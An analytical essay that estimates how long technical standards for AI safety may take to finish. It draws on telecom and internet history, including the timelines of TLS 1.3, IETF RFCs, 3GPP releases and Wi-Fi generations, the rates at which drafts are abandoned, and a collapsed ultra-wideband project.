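# How long technical standards for AI safety are likely to take, judged by telecom history

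## What counts as a finished standard, and how the forecast is built

A technical standard is a written set of rules that many separate organisations agree to follow when they build, test or run something. For example, a phone's browser can load a page from a bank's website that nobody else on the network can read, because the browser and the bank's server both follow Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". The companies that wrote the two programs may never have been in contact. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018) defines the current version. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's basic protocols.

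Governments, companies and researchers now want comparable rules for artificial intelligence, but it is hard to predict when they will be ready. Telecom and internet standards offer one way to estimate this, because engineers have written them for decades and many of the dates are public.

TLS is an interoperability standard, which lets products from different makers work together. An evaluation standard sets rules for how testers examine an AI system and report the results. A safety standard sets out what a developer must do to keep an AI system's risks acceptable. A browser that ignores TLS cannot open a bank's site, so its maker has an immediate reason to conform, and two engineers can check conformity by connecting their programs. Two laboratories can follow the same evaluation procedure and still disagree about whether it measures the right thing. A safety standard also requires someone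 to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a firm that ignores that limit may lose nothing until a customer, an insurer or a law requires it to comply.

### The bodies that write standards

A standards body is an organisation in which companies, governments or individuals agree on shared technical rules. Most work by consensus, meaning broad agreement. Participants must address objections but do not always need to be unanimous. The seven bodies relevant to AI and telecoms differ mainly in who their members are.

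Two of these bodies are made up of individual participants. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join a mailing list, post a draft or attend a meeting. It decides by "rough consensus". Participants hum for or against a proposal, a habit that Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, traces to the principle that a majority should not simply outvote the rest. IETF documents are free to read and are called RFCs, short for "Request for Comments". IEEE 802 is the committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that develops the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards. Engineers earn a personal vote there by attending meetings, and technical decisions need 75% approval. Its standards are numbered, such as 802.11 for Wi-Fi.

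The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), whose members are mostly companies, writes the specifications for mobile networks. A specification is a written technical description that others can build to, whether or not a standards body has approved it. Firms join 3GPP through one of seven regional telecom bodies. They aim for consensus but can hold a vote with a 71% threshold if they don't reach it. 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered bundles called releases. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is also made up of member organisations, mostly firms and universities. Its working groups seek consensus, and the wider membership reviews the result. The final texts, called Recommendations, cover web technologies such as the CSS style language.

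National delegations dominate the other three. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Its members are governments, though companies can also join, and its study groups work by consensus. Its Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) run a joint committee for information technology, where each country is represented by one national body. A draft becomes an International Standard if two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts. Their national bodies cast weighted votes, and every member country must adopt the resulting European Standards and withdraw any national standards that conflict.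 Some European Standards, called harmonised standards, have a legal benefit under EU law.

Outsiders can see much more of the IETF's work than of ITU-T's or 3GPP's. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers can observe of standards work, which it divides into seven components: participants, organisations, technical groups, documents, collaboration tools, governance, and implementation and deployment. The paper is a draft dated July 2026, submitted to a group at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart, and is not an IETF product. Most of these components are publicly recorded at the IETF. Its online register, the Datatracker, logs draft versions, status changes and reviewers' ballots, and in March 2026 its mail archive contained about 3 million messages from almost 1,400 lists. ITU-T and 3GPP generally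 restrict working documents and meeting records to members.

This unevenness affects any forecast based on the record. Publication dates are reliable, but start dates are less so because drafts change names, authors and working groups. Figures on individual companies need heavy cleaning. Perkins and colleagues counted 282 variants of "Huawei" in the Datatracker. Evidence about use is the weakest, because publishing a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to implement it, and data on implementation are often hard to find. Perkins and colleagues also warn that apparent differences between standards bodies may come from their structure, such as whether participation is open or limited to members. Times measured at the IETF, which is popular with researchers partly because its records are open, may therefore be a poor guide to a body made up of national delegations.

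### From first draft to publication

The IETF's openness makes it possible to follow one standard almost day by day. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) describes the route. It is a consolidated rewrite of the IETF's rules, which the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation* group was still reviewing in July 2026. Someone posts an Internet-Draft, a public working document with no formal status. A working group, a team of volunteers with a charter for one topic, revises it until its chairs issue a "last call" for objections within the group. The text then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of senior IETF engineers that approves standards. The IESG opens a second last call to the whole IETF, reviews the comments and decides. If it approves the text, editors prepare it and publish it as an RFC.

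Under IETF rules, a simple and uncontroversial text could in principle get through the process in little more than a month. A draft must stay public for at least two weeks before anyone recommends action on it, and the IETF-wide last call for a working group's document must also last at least two weeks.

TLS 1.3 took more than four years. The IETF's log for the document starts with a working-group draft on 17 April 2014, and the group revised it for 31 months before its first last call on 22 November 2016. Sean Turner, who steered the document through the process, then held it back so that cryptographers could look for flaws. It reached the IESG on 28 April 2017 but returned to the group. Turner opened a second last call on 3 July and suspended it on 20 July because TLS 1.3 connections were failing more often than expected in the field. A third followed on 12 January 2018, and the document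 went back to the IESG on 15 February. On 7 March, IESG member Alexey Melnikov entered a "discuss", which blocks approval until the objection is resolved, because he wanted clarity about new requirements for software using the older TLS 1.2. He changed his position to "yes" the same day. The IESG approved the document on 21 March, and the RFC appeared on 10 August 2018.

Most of that time went to design, outside review and repairs after field tests, and hardly any was procedural waiting. By the end, more than ten independent implementations could work with one another. *Process Document Anachronisms* (2026), an Internet-Draft about gaps between the IETF's rules and its practice, similarly describes review as generally stricter than the written rules require.

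Even then the RFC was only a "Proposed Standard", the lower of two levels. An "Internet Standard", the upper level, must have spent at least six months at the lower level and have at least two independent, interoperating implementations in widespread and successful use. Reaching the upper level is a poor test of whether a standard is finished. Turner noted in the write-up for the IESG that TLS 1.2, on which much of the web already depended, was itself a Proposed Standard. The text can also change after publication, as it did when the IETF approved a revised version of TLS 1.3 in August 2025.

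### Four dates instead of one

"Finished" can mean several things, so the forecast dates four points separately.

- **Start of work** is the date of the first draft or formal proposal that a standards body takes up.
- **Publication** is the date on which the body issues the approved text. For the IETF that means the RFC, at either level.
- **Wide use** is the point at which about half of the relevant products, traffic or firms follow the standard.
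- **Legal force** is the date from which a law requires the standard or gives a legal benefit for following it.

The last two can come in either order, and a standard may reach one and never the other.

SecurityWeek's *IETF Publishes TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* gives the usual figure for how long TLS 1.3 took, "nearly four years of work and 28 drafts". That count stops at approval, and the editors needed almost five more months before publication.

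Use came later still, passing half of web pages between 2020 and 2021. According to the *Security* chapter of the Web Almanac, a yearly survey of websites, TLS 1.3 served 43% of desktop pages and 45% of mobile pages in 2020, and 60% and 62% in 2021. *TLS 1.3 is now supported by about 1 in every 5 HTTPS servers* (Kopriva, 2020) counted servers instead of pages and found support at just over 20% in the last quarter of 2020. A plausible reason for the lower figure is that one large hosting company can upgrade thousands of sites at once, while a count of servers gives every neglected machine equal weight.

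Legal force is harder to determine. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, required government servers and clients to support TLS 1.3 by 1 January 2024. Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), directs federal officials to issue requirements for agencies to support TLS 1.3 or a successor as soon as practicable, and no later than 2 January 2030. Neither measure is a general law for private companies.

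| Point for TLS 1.3 | Date | Years from first draft | Years from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| IESG approval | March 2018 | 3.9 | – |
| Publication | August 2018 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Half of surveyed web pages | between the 2020 and 2021 surveys | about 6 to 7 | about 2 to 3 |
| NIST deadline for US government systems | January 2024 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Latest date under the executive order | January 2030 | 15.7 | 11.4 |

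The same standard took two years or nearly sixteen, depending on which events count as its start and finish. A claim that AI standards will take "about four years" cannot be checked until someone specifies both events.

### Base rates and the steps of the forecast

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster picks for the comparison. A homeowner who wants to know when the council will approve her loft conversion would usually do better to find out how long it took over the last fifty loft conversions in the district than to study the merits of her own plans. Those times already include delays she would not think to allow for, such as lost forms and objecting neighbours.

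Her difficulty is which fifty to pick, and standards raise the same one. TLS 1.3 alone is a reference class of one. Security protocols at the IETF are a closer match for some AI standards than telecom standards in general, but there are fewer of them, and one unusual case can drag the average around. The broad class has plenty of cases and mixes in many that have little in common with testing an AI model. AI standards themselves are too young to supply a long record. The forecast therefore starts from telecom and internet history and corrects for differences afterwards, in this order:

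1. Define "finished" as the four dates above.
2. Measure how long standards bodies have taken to get from the start of work to publication.
3. Allow for proposals that never reach publication. A sample of published standards leaves them out and makes success look more certain than it is.
4. Add the delay that arises when rival companies back incompatible specifications, or when an important company refuses to adopt the one that others accept.
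5. Add the time from publication to wide use and, separately, to legal force.
6. Adjust for the ways in which AI differs from telecoms, whether they speed the work up or slow it down.
7. Apply the result to standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), then to evaluation standards and safety standards.

If two successive stages each have a 75% chance of finishing within five years, the chance of finishing both within ten years is usually higher than 75%, because a quick stage can make up for a slow one. Adding the two five-year estimates therefore usually gives too late a date for a 75% forecast. If the stages are independent, the chance that both overrun is only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. But they may not be independent. A dispute between companies that delays publication can also delay adoption, which brings the chance of finishing both within ten years closer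 to 75%.

Each forecast gives a 25%, a 50% and a 75% date for each point, plus the chance that the point is never reached. The dates are original estimates, worked out from the historical figures beside them, and they assume that the point is reached. "Never" covers proposals that their backers abandon and those that a rival replaces first. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the three dates for publication are 2028, 2030 and 2034, and the chance of "never" is 20%. The chance of a published standard by the end of 2034 is then 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, rather than 75%.

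In that example the later dates are further apart than the earlier ones. Most real forecasts should have the same shape, because a standards body's rules set a minimum time for a text to advance, but nothing limits how long a dispute can last.

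## How long standards bodies take to publish

TLS 1.3 took 4.3 years from first draft to publication, but one case is not enough to tell whether that was slow. Researchers have measured how long many other standards took, nearly all of them at the IETF.

### What two studies of the IETF measured

*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) compares 20 randomly chosen RFCs from 2018 with 20 each from 2008 and 1998. Huitema counted the days from the first draft in the Datatracker to publication, and asked the 2018 authors what had delayed publication. The median time was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 (3.3 years) in 2018. The 1998 median covers only 18 RFCs because the other two have no known start date.

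In the 2018 sample, the fastest quarter of documents took less than 715 days (2.0 years) and the slowest quarter took more than 1,537 days (4.2 years). These cut-offs, called quartiles, correspond to the 25% and 75% dates of a forecast. Someone who knew only that a draft would eventually become an RFC could have given it a one-in-four chance of getting there within two years. In 1998, the slowest quarter took more than 442 days, while only three of the 20 documents from 2018 took less than that.

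In Huitema's 2018 data, about 80% of the time to publication came before the IETF-wide last call. Huitema calls this period the working group stage, though it includes the time an author spends finding a group to adopt the draft. It averaged 948 days, 285 of them before adoption. Review by the wider IETF and its steering group averaged 117 days, and editing and publication averaged 118. That last step includes a final check by the authors, which the IETF calls AUTH48 because it should take 48 hours, but which averaged 39 days.

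His table mistakenly repeats the figures for RFC 8472 in the row for its companion, RFC 8471, which took 1,456 days by the dates he lists. Correcting the row leaves the 2018 median unchanged, but it changes the median for standards-track protocol specifications, which matters more for forecasting. The corrected median for the eight such specifications among the 20 documents is 1,516 days, or 4.2 years. The seven informational documents that went through the IETF's consensus process had a median of 1,196 days, or 3.3 years. Eight documents are a very small sample, but protocols that other engineers must implement do seem to take longer than documents that describe or advise.

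The start date is the main weakness in all these figures, because work can begin well before the first public draft. Engineers first defined CUBIC, a method for controlling how fast computers send data, in 2005, and Linux adopted it soon afterwards. The first draft of its RFC dates from 2014 and the RFC was published in 2018, so the recorded time is 3.3 years, although the technology was 13 years old by then. Another RFC in the sample, which retired two weak encryption methods, took only 548 days because a similar draft had already stalled in a different working group. The quickest, at 270 days, was an opinion piece that selected experts had read privately before the first public draft.

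*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) is the larger study, covering all 5,707 RFCs published from 2001 to 2020 that have usable Datatracker records. Its introduction gives the time an RFC takes "on average" as 469 days for 2001 and 1,170 for 2020, but the body of the paper shows that both figures are medians. The mean for 2001 would probably be higher, since a few very slow documents pull a mean upwards, and means should not be compared with medians.

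The studies seem to disagree about the years after 2008. Huitema concludes that the IETF took about as long in 2018 as it had ten years earlier, while McQuistin and colleagues describe a clear lengthening from 2001 to 2020. Huitema's small samples explain most of the gap. Publication times vary so widely that the median of 20 documents will typically be about 170 days from the true value by chance alone (a rough calculation that assumes a bell-shaped spread), so the 140-day rise between his 2008 and 2018 samples could be real or noise. The two sets of figures also fit together if much of the slowdown happened before 2008. McQuistin and colleagues' figures start at 469 days, already above Huitema's 1998 median, and end within two months of his 2018 median. A forecaster can be confident that publication took around three years by the late 2010s, but much less confident that it was still getting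 slower.

Both studies count only published documents, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new draft will be published. Both also have limited data on what happened inside the working groups. The 2018 histories lack dates for the groups' internal last calls, and McQuistin and colleagues note that some discussion has moved from the mailing lists they analysed to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

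### Newer and conflicting figures

Castro (2022), a co-author of the larger study, told working group chairs that time to publish had tripled, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise in the published medians. *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, by long-standing IETF participant Geoff Huston (2024), gives a far longer time of six to eight years, about four times as long as 20 years before.

That figure is hard to reconcile with his other numbers, which moved much less. The median would have had to almost double between 2020 and 2024, and his slides do not explain how he measured it. The average age of drafts in the IETF's repository was 825 days in February 2024, up from about 747 days in August 2020, which he reported in *The making of an RFC in today's IETF* (2020), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Age in the repository is an imperfect guide because it includes drafts that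 nobody will finish, but a jump to six years should have shown up there. The IETF published 208 RFCs in 2025, down from 309 in 2020 but the same as Huitema's count for 2018.

Individual cases since 2020 look much like the older medians. *The “simple” 38 step journey to getting an RFC* (benjojo, 2024) describes three people working for about three and a half years on what became RFC 9687. Some documents wait far longer. In December 2025, the RFC Editor's *Publication Queue* listed one draft that had spent 188 weeks there after leaving its authors' hands, and another at 101 weeks. Many such drafts belong to clusters of documents that refer to one another and must be published together, so one late document delays the others. On this evidence, 3.3 years remains the best central figure for the IETF, and Huston's six to eight years indicates how long the slow cases can take.

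### TLS 1.3 by stage

TLS 1.3 took 1,576 days, according to its log. Design took 950 days, up to the first working group last call. Outside review, field tests and repairs took another 450, approval took 34, and editing took 142.

Huitema records the first two periods as one working group stage of 1,400 days. That is correct under his definitions, but it leaves out the document's first trip to the steering group in 2017 and its return. The figure of 34 days for the approval stage is therefore an understatement, because the document went through part of that stage twice. The editing stage was slow because editors and authors were trying out GitHub to track changes, and because the author and the responsible steering group member checked every edit in case it broke something that researchers had already analysed. That final check took 57 days.

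TLS 1.3 was slow but not unusual for 2018. It falls just inside the slowest quarter of all 20 documents and close to the middle of the eight protocol specifications. It also had advantages that most drafts lack. It began as a working group document, so no time was spent finding a group to adopt it. Academic researchers checked its security for free, and by publication the project's own list had 21 implementations. A new protocol without these advantages would be unlikely to go faster.

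### Why publication slowed

McQuistin and colleagues found that the time taken to publish an RFC more than doubled while median page counts stayed flat. Time to publication closely tracked the number of draft versions. Newer RFCs also cite more earlier documents, and more than 30% of those published in 2020 updated or replaced an existing one, but neither measure tracked time to publication closely. The share of RFC authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. More readers raise more objections, and each objection can lead to another revision.

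In a 2020 article, Huston argued that the slowdown came from a change in the purpose of RFCs. Early RFCs described working software and invited corrections, but later ones became the reference text that software has to follow, so in his view reviewers began to hunt for every flaw. His example was a 28-page draft with a simple message, that networks often drop fragmented packets. It took 29 months and 22 revisions, and he still found errors in the version that had passed every review. The economist Timothy Simcoe attributes much of the slowdown in the 1990s to rising commercial stakes.

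RFC authors in the 2018 sample gave more mundane reasons for delays. A proposal for routing data-centre traffic waited for the industry to adopt the technology. The CUBIC RFC got low priority because the software already worked, and at one point only one person was writing it. The final author check of another document took 99 days, mostly because one author had other duties, including a seat on the steering group. Volunteers do most of this work alongside paid jobs, so calendar time is a poor measure of effort.

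A slow process might still be worth having if it produced standards that people use. McQuistin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether an RFC would be successfully deployed, based on features of the document, its authors and the emails about it. They started from an existing set of 251 RFCs, published between 1983 and 2011, that experts had labelled as successfully deployed or not, and kept the 155 with full records. Their best version ranked a deployed RFC above an undeployed one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

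The number of days an RFC took to publish had no statistically detectable effect on deployment (p = 0.34). With 155 documents, the test could have missed a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that longer deliberation leads to wider use. RFCs were more likely to be deployed if they replaced an earlier version or if only the two ends of a connection had to implement them. The odds of deployment were about two-thirds lower for changes that might have to reach the whole internet.

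It is unclear whether a young field would escape the slowdown. In the chat log from Huston's talk (IETF, 2024), Castro asked whether drafts in new areas publish faster because they have no older systems to stay compatible with, but nobody there had an answer. The 2018 sample is mixed. A redesign of the routing protocol OSPFv3 took 5.1 years, partly because of an early attempt to make old and new versions run side by side. But the two Token Binding documents, which defined a new way to tie login tokens to a secure connection, took 3.4 and 4.0 years even without older systems to support. They fitted no existing working group, so the IETF had to set one up.

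### Release dates at 3GPP

Most of the other bodies publish project dates but don't offer outsiders a random sample, so their figures rest on far fewer cases. Perkins and colleagues warn that dates from different bodies may also mark different stages of the work.

3GPP develops its standards in scheduled releases. For each release, its engineers define what a service should do, then the architecture, then the detailed protocols. The release "freezes" on a fixed date, after which they accept corrections but no new functions. A feature that misses the freeze moves to the next release.

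Work on Release 15, the first 5G release, began with a radio study that 3GPP approved in March 2016. In March 2017 3GPP's members agreed to bring forward a partial version that relied on existing 4G networks, and they finished it that December. The version that could run without 4G followed in June 2018, and the last postponed parts came in March 2019. The work took 21, 27 or 36 months, depending on which of the three counts as 5G. 4G took four years, from the start of its study at the end of 2004 to frozen specifications at the end of 2008.

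Later 3GPP releases have come out about every two years, in mid-2020, mid-2022 and mid-2024. The release dates are fixed, but the contents are uncertain, and a single capability can take longer than two years. Engineers began studying 5G in unlicensed radio bands in 2017, for example, and the specifications came out with Release 16 in 2020.

### Wi-Fi at IEEE 802.11

The IEEE approves the scope of each 802.11 standard at the start, in a project authorisation, and publishes the standard once enough voters are satisfied. A task group writes a draft, puts it to a ballot, answers the comments, and ballots again until the draft passes. The first ballot on 802.11ax, sold as Wi-Fi 6, fell short of the 75% approval it needed.

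The last four main generations of Wi-Fi took between five and seven years from project approval to publication:

- 802.11n (Wi-Fi 4), from September 2003 to October 2009, took 6.1 years, a period that a dispute between rival groups of companies prolonged.
- 802.11ac (Wi-Fi 5), from September 2008 to December 2013, took 5.2 years.
- 802.11ax (Wi-Fi 6), from March 2014 to May 2021, took 7.2 years.
- 802.11be (Wi-Fi 7), from March 2019 to July 2025, took 6.3 years.

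Even these figures leave out the study group that usually meets for some months before the project exists. All four are formally amendments to the same base standard, although each redesigned much of the radio. 802.11g, also an amendment, was a smaller change that mostly applied an existing radio technique in a more widely used frequency band. It took 2.7 years, from September 2000 to June 2003.

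### ISO/IEC and ITU-T

When the national bodies approve a new ISO/IEC project, the committee chooses a deadline of 18, 24 or 36 months for publication. Ballots take up much of that time. Members usually get 8 weeks to comment on the committee draft, 12 to vote on the draft standard and 8 to vote on the final text, a total of 28 weeks without counting revisions. ISO estimates on its website that a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. That is close to the IETF medians, but it is a rounded figure and doesn't show how much the time varies between standards.

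A specification can also arrive at ISO/IEC nearly finished. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), a paper on a proposed format for listing AI system components, contrasts the staged committee route with one in which an open community develops the text before taking it to a formal body. Its examples include SPDX, a format for listing software components that was developed at the Linux Foundation. The community released the first version in 2011, and SPDX became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. Measuring only from the ISO/IEC ballot would leave out almost all of that decade.

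ITU-T has the shortest headline figure of these bodies, an average of two months by ITU's estimate. This is for the Alternative Approval Process, which most of its Recommendations have gone through since 2001. Once a study group agrees that a text is mature, members have a four-week last call, and the Recommendation is approved if nobody raises a substantial objection. ITU estimates that approval and publication took around four years before the mid-1990s.

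The two-month figure covers only the final step, so it is best compared with the 117 days that IETF documents spent in review. Drafting comes earlier and can take up much of a four-year study period. Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications cannot use the fast route. They need a formal consultation of at least three months and a decision at a later study group meeting. A rule about acceptable AI risk would probably have to follow this slower process.

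### What moves the answer most

| Body | Start point | End point | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, all RFCs of 2020 | First draft | Publication | Median 3.2 years | McQuistin and colleagues |
| IETF, sample of 20 from 2018 | First draft | Publication | Median 3.3 years; middle half 2.0 to 4.2 | Huitema |
| IETF, the 8 protocol specifications in that sample | First draft | Publication | Median 4.2 years | Calculated from Huitema's dates |
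| 3GPP, first 5G release | Approval of study | 5G that runs without 4G | 2.3 years | 3GPP release dates |
| 3GPP, later releases | Previous release | Next release | About 2 years | 3GPP release dates |
| IEEE 802.11, four Wi-Fi generations | Project approval | Publication | 5.2 to 7.2 years | IEEE project dates |
| ISO/IEC | First proposal | Publication | About 3 years | ISO's estimate |
| ITU-T, fast route | Mature text | Approval | About 2 months | ITU's estimate |

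Within a single standards body, publication time depends most on how much of the design is new. At the IETF, a short extension that lets WebSockets, which keep a web page connected to a server, run over a newer version of the web's main protocol took 327 days. The OSPFv3 redesign took almost six times as long. 802.11ax took more than two and a half times as long as 802.11g. Page count is a poor measure of how much is new. A 158-page description of a network service took 771 days in the 2018 sample, while an eight-page Token Binding document took 1,228.

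Differences in speed between standards bodies depend more on the schedule than on the size of the system. 3GPP produced the first 5G release in less than half the time that any of the four Wi-Fi generations needed, although a mobile network is a much larger system. But 3GPP also had paying member companies with full-time delegates, operators waiting to buy, and a willingness to publish part of the system first, so another body could not expect the same result by copying only its deadline.

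The 2018 quartiles are the best starting point for a standard not yet written at a body without fixed release dates. They give a 25% chance of publication within 2.0 years of the first draft, 50% within 3.3 and 75% within 4.2, if it is published at all. They come from a random sample, and the larger IETF study and ISO's estimate have similar midpoints. The starting estimate should be nearer four years for a new protocol with many parts, and nearer six for one on the scale of a Wi-Fi generation. One to two years is reasonable for an extension to something that already works, or for a text that a community has tested before submitting it.

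## Allowing for proposals that are never published

Huitema's quartiles of 2.0, 3.3 and 4.2 years describe only drafts that became RFCs, and most drafts never do. Suppose 100 engineers each post a draft, and 24 of the drafts become RFCs after a median of 3.3 years. The median time for all 100 drafts is undefined, because more than half never become RFCs.

Unfinished work also distorts the figures. Drafts begun in the past few years have an end date only if their authors finished them quickly or soon dropped them, because the slower ones are still in progress.

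### How many drafts become RFCs

In *Learning When to Quit* (2024), Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino dealt with both problems by following each proposal forward from its first draft. They used the IETF's public archive and linked drafts that had changed name or moved into a working group. They counted a proposal as abandoned if it had not become an RFC and nobody had posted a new version in the 24 months before their data ended, in September 2015. Almost half of the drafts begun since 2010 were still active by that test, so they kept only proposals from 1996 to 2009.

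Of the 16,091 proposals that remained, 3,857 (24%) became RFCs. The share was 56% for the 3,932 drafts that began inside a working group and 14% for the rest. These counts are from the online appendix to a 2025 economics journal article by Ganglmair and colleagues. Simcoe had earlier found a share of about 60% for working group drafts from 1993 to 2003, which is close enough to suggest that the figure is stable. Working groups tend to take on drafts that already have support, so their higher share doesn't measure how much they help.

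Ideas from abandoned drafts sometimes still reach a standard, as happened with the RFC that retired two weak encryption methods. The share of ideas that eventually reach some standard must therefore be higher than the share of drafts that do.

### Why authors give up

Ganglmair and colleagues also built a model of the decision to continue or quit. The authors of a draft do not know whether it can win consensus. A proportion *p* of drafts can, and each version of such a draft has a probability *b* of bringing agreement. The other drafts never get there, however often their authors revise them. Each version that fails to bring agreement makes the authors a little more pessimistic, by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

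belief that the draft can succeed, after *t* versions without agreement = *p*(1 − *b*)ᵗ / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *b*)ᵗ]

The numerator is the share of drafts that could succeed but have not yet reached agreement, and the denominator adds the drafts that could never succeed. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate *p* at 0.59 and *b* at 0.17 in their 2018 working paper, revised in 2019, and the later appendix gives *b* as 0.172. Authors who start out 59% confident that their draft can succeed should then be 36% confident after five versions without agreement and 18% confident after ten. After five, the next revision has about a 6% chance of bringing agreement.

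Authors quit when another revision takes more effort than the chance of success is worth. The economists measured the value of a finished RFC by how often US patents cite it. This is a rough proxy, but published standards averaged about 12 citations and abandoned drafts fewer than one. Once a draft has agreement, its authors stop worrying about failure and keep revising as long as the improvement is worth the effort.

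By these estimates, only 31% of the drafts that could win consensus become RFCs. Their writers give up on the rest too early to reach consensus. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.31 gives 18%, not 24%, because the economists fitted the model only to proposals for standards, of which 15% succeeded. The 24% also includes informational and experimental documents, which are easier to publish.

The counts of published drafts are much more reliable than the estimate that 59% could succeed. Under other assumptions and samples in the working paper, *p* ranges from 0.32 to 0.75, and *b* doubles to 0.35 for drafts that began in a working group. A forecast should rely on the counts and use the model to understand why drafts fail.

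The model also suggests which drafts have their outcome decided sooner. In a variant with a higher overall *b*, the estimate of *b* was 0.15 for the quarter of drafts that attracted the fewest emails and 0.34 for the quarter that attracted the most. It was also higher when the emails came from both company and non-company addresses than when they came from only one of the two. Both patterns are correlations, and a promising draft may simply attract more email.

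### A worked forecast

If a draft posted on 1 January 2026 becomes an RFC, Huitema's quartiles give a 25% chance that it is published by 17 December 2027, 50% by 6 May 2029 and 75% by 18 March 2030. Multiplying each percentage by the probability that the draft becomes an RFC gives the overall chance of publication by that date.

| Date | Share of eventual RFCs out by then | Chance for a working group draft (60% succeed) | Chance for any draft (24% succeed) |
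|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2027 | 25% | 15% | 6% |
| 6 May 2029 | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| 18 March 2030 | 75% | 45% | 18% |
| Never | – | 40% | 76% |

Even the working group draft has less than a 50% chance of being published by March 2030, more than four years after it started. Its chance reaches 50% only when 83% of the drafts that eventually become RFCs have been published, which is some time later. The chance for a draft picked at random from everything people post never reaches 50%.

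The calculation combines success rates and timings from different periods. The 60% comes from drafts of 1993–2003 and the 24% from drafts of 1996–2009, while the timings come from RFCs published in 2018. Publication took much longer by then, and if longer waits cause more authors to give up, the chance of success today is lower than either figure. Huitema's timings also often start before a group adopts the draft, while the 56% that supports Simcoe's figure covers only drafts that began in a group.

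These problems affect the estimate less than the kind of draft does. If the true share of working group drafts that get published were 50% instead of 60%, the chance of publication by March 2030 would fall from 45% to 38%. Treating the same document as an ordinary draft would cut the chance to 18%. Ganglmair and colleagues studied only the IETF, so applying 60% to a project that ISO/IEC or the IEEE has formally approved is an assumption, but a reasonable one because formal approval also filters out proposals with little support.

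### Updating for work already under way

Many efforts that interest a forecaster started years ago, and the time they have already taken is evidence. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for waiting times when some of the waits have not ended, and it counts the unfinished cases instead of discarding them.

On the figures above, if 100 working group drafts are posted on 1 January 2026, 30 will be RFCs by 6 May 2029, 30 will become RFCs later, and 40 never will. If all we know about a draft is that it is still unpublished on that day, its chance of ever becoming an RFC is 30 in 70, or 43%, down from 60% at the start.

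Someone who can see that the authors are still posting new versions should be more optimistic, because failures tend to come early. Almost 40% of the proposals for standards never got a second version. Abandoned drafts averaged about two versions, and versions came about three months apart. Drafts that fail inside a working group probably last longer than that, so assume that a quarter of the 40 failures are still active in May 2029. The chance of success is then 30 in 40, or 75%. In general:

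chance of eventual publication = *q*(1 − *F*) / [*q*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*A*]

Here *q* is the initial chance of publication, *F* is the share of eventual RFCs already published, and *A* is the share of eventual failures that would still look active. Setting *A* to 1 gives the 43%, and setting it to 0.25 gives the 75%.

The median publication date for drafts that eventually become RFCs also slips ten months, from May 2029 to March 2030, because half of the 30 later RFCs appear by 18 March 2030. The chance of publication by March 2030 is now 15 in 70 (21%) for a draft known only to be unpublished and 15 in 40 (38%) for one that is still active, compared with 45% when first posted. An old, active draft can therefore be more likely than a new one to be published eventually, but less likely to be published by a given date.

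The version counts in the IETF data broadly support this. By the eighth version, about 10% of proposals for standards are published with each new version and fewer than 10% drop out. If those rates hold, a draft at that stage has a better than even chance of being published, compared with 15% when it first appeared.

### Ultra-wideband radio at the IEEE

Activity counts as a good sign in the calculation, but a committee can also stay active because it is stuck. On 11 December 2002, the IEEE approved 802.15.3a, a project for ultra-wideband radio with a target of at least 110 megabits per second. Ultra-wideband sends data quickly over a few metres by spreading a weak signal across a very wide range of frequencies.

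By September 2003 two designs remained, and Light Reading's *UWB in Limbo* (2003) reported that a meeting in Singapore had failed to choose between them. Two months later the leading design, multiband OFDM, received 58% of a confirmation vote (96 to 69), short of the 75% it needed. According to Miller's *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (2003), many opponents doubted that the design would meet the US Federal Communications Commission's rules on interference, and some wanted firm promises of royalty-free patent licences.

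In May 2004 the IEEE approved a revised plan, with a finished text still expected by July 2005. On 19 January 2006 the group voted to disband, with 94.7% in favour, according to Microwave Journal's *UWB Standardization Collapses*. The project had lasted 3.1 years.

Accounts differ on why the 802.15.3a project was withdrawn. Heile, the group's chair, described a "total deadlock" between two industry alliances in a 2006 email to IEEE staff, *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*. He wrote that one alliance would accept a joint proposal, while the other would not and had enough votes to block progress. He added that regulatory hurdles played no part in the decision to stop, although it was probably too early to write a standard anyway. Microwave Journal blamed both camps. CommLawBlog's *FCC Wraps Up Ultra Long Ultra Wideband Proceeding* (2010) also blamed quarrelling manufacturers rather than the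 technology. The objections of 2003 were largely about regulation, but Heile watched the votes for three years, so his account is a better guide to why nobody could resolve them.

The multiband camp turned to another standards body, the European computer makers' association Ecma, in August 2005, before the IEEE project stopped. Both camps said they would keep selling products. The IEEE project counts as a failure under the definition of "never" used here, even though specifications for ultra-wideband radio existed.

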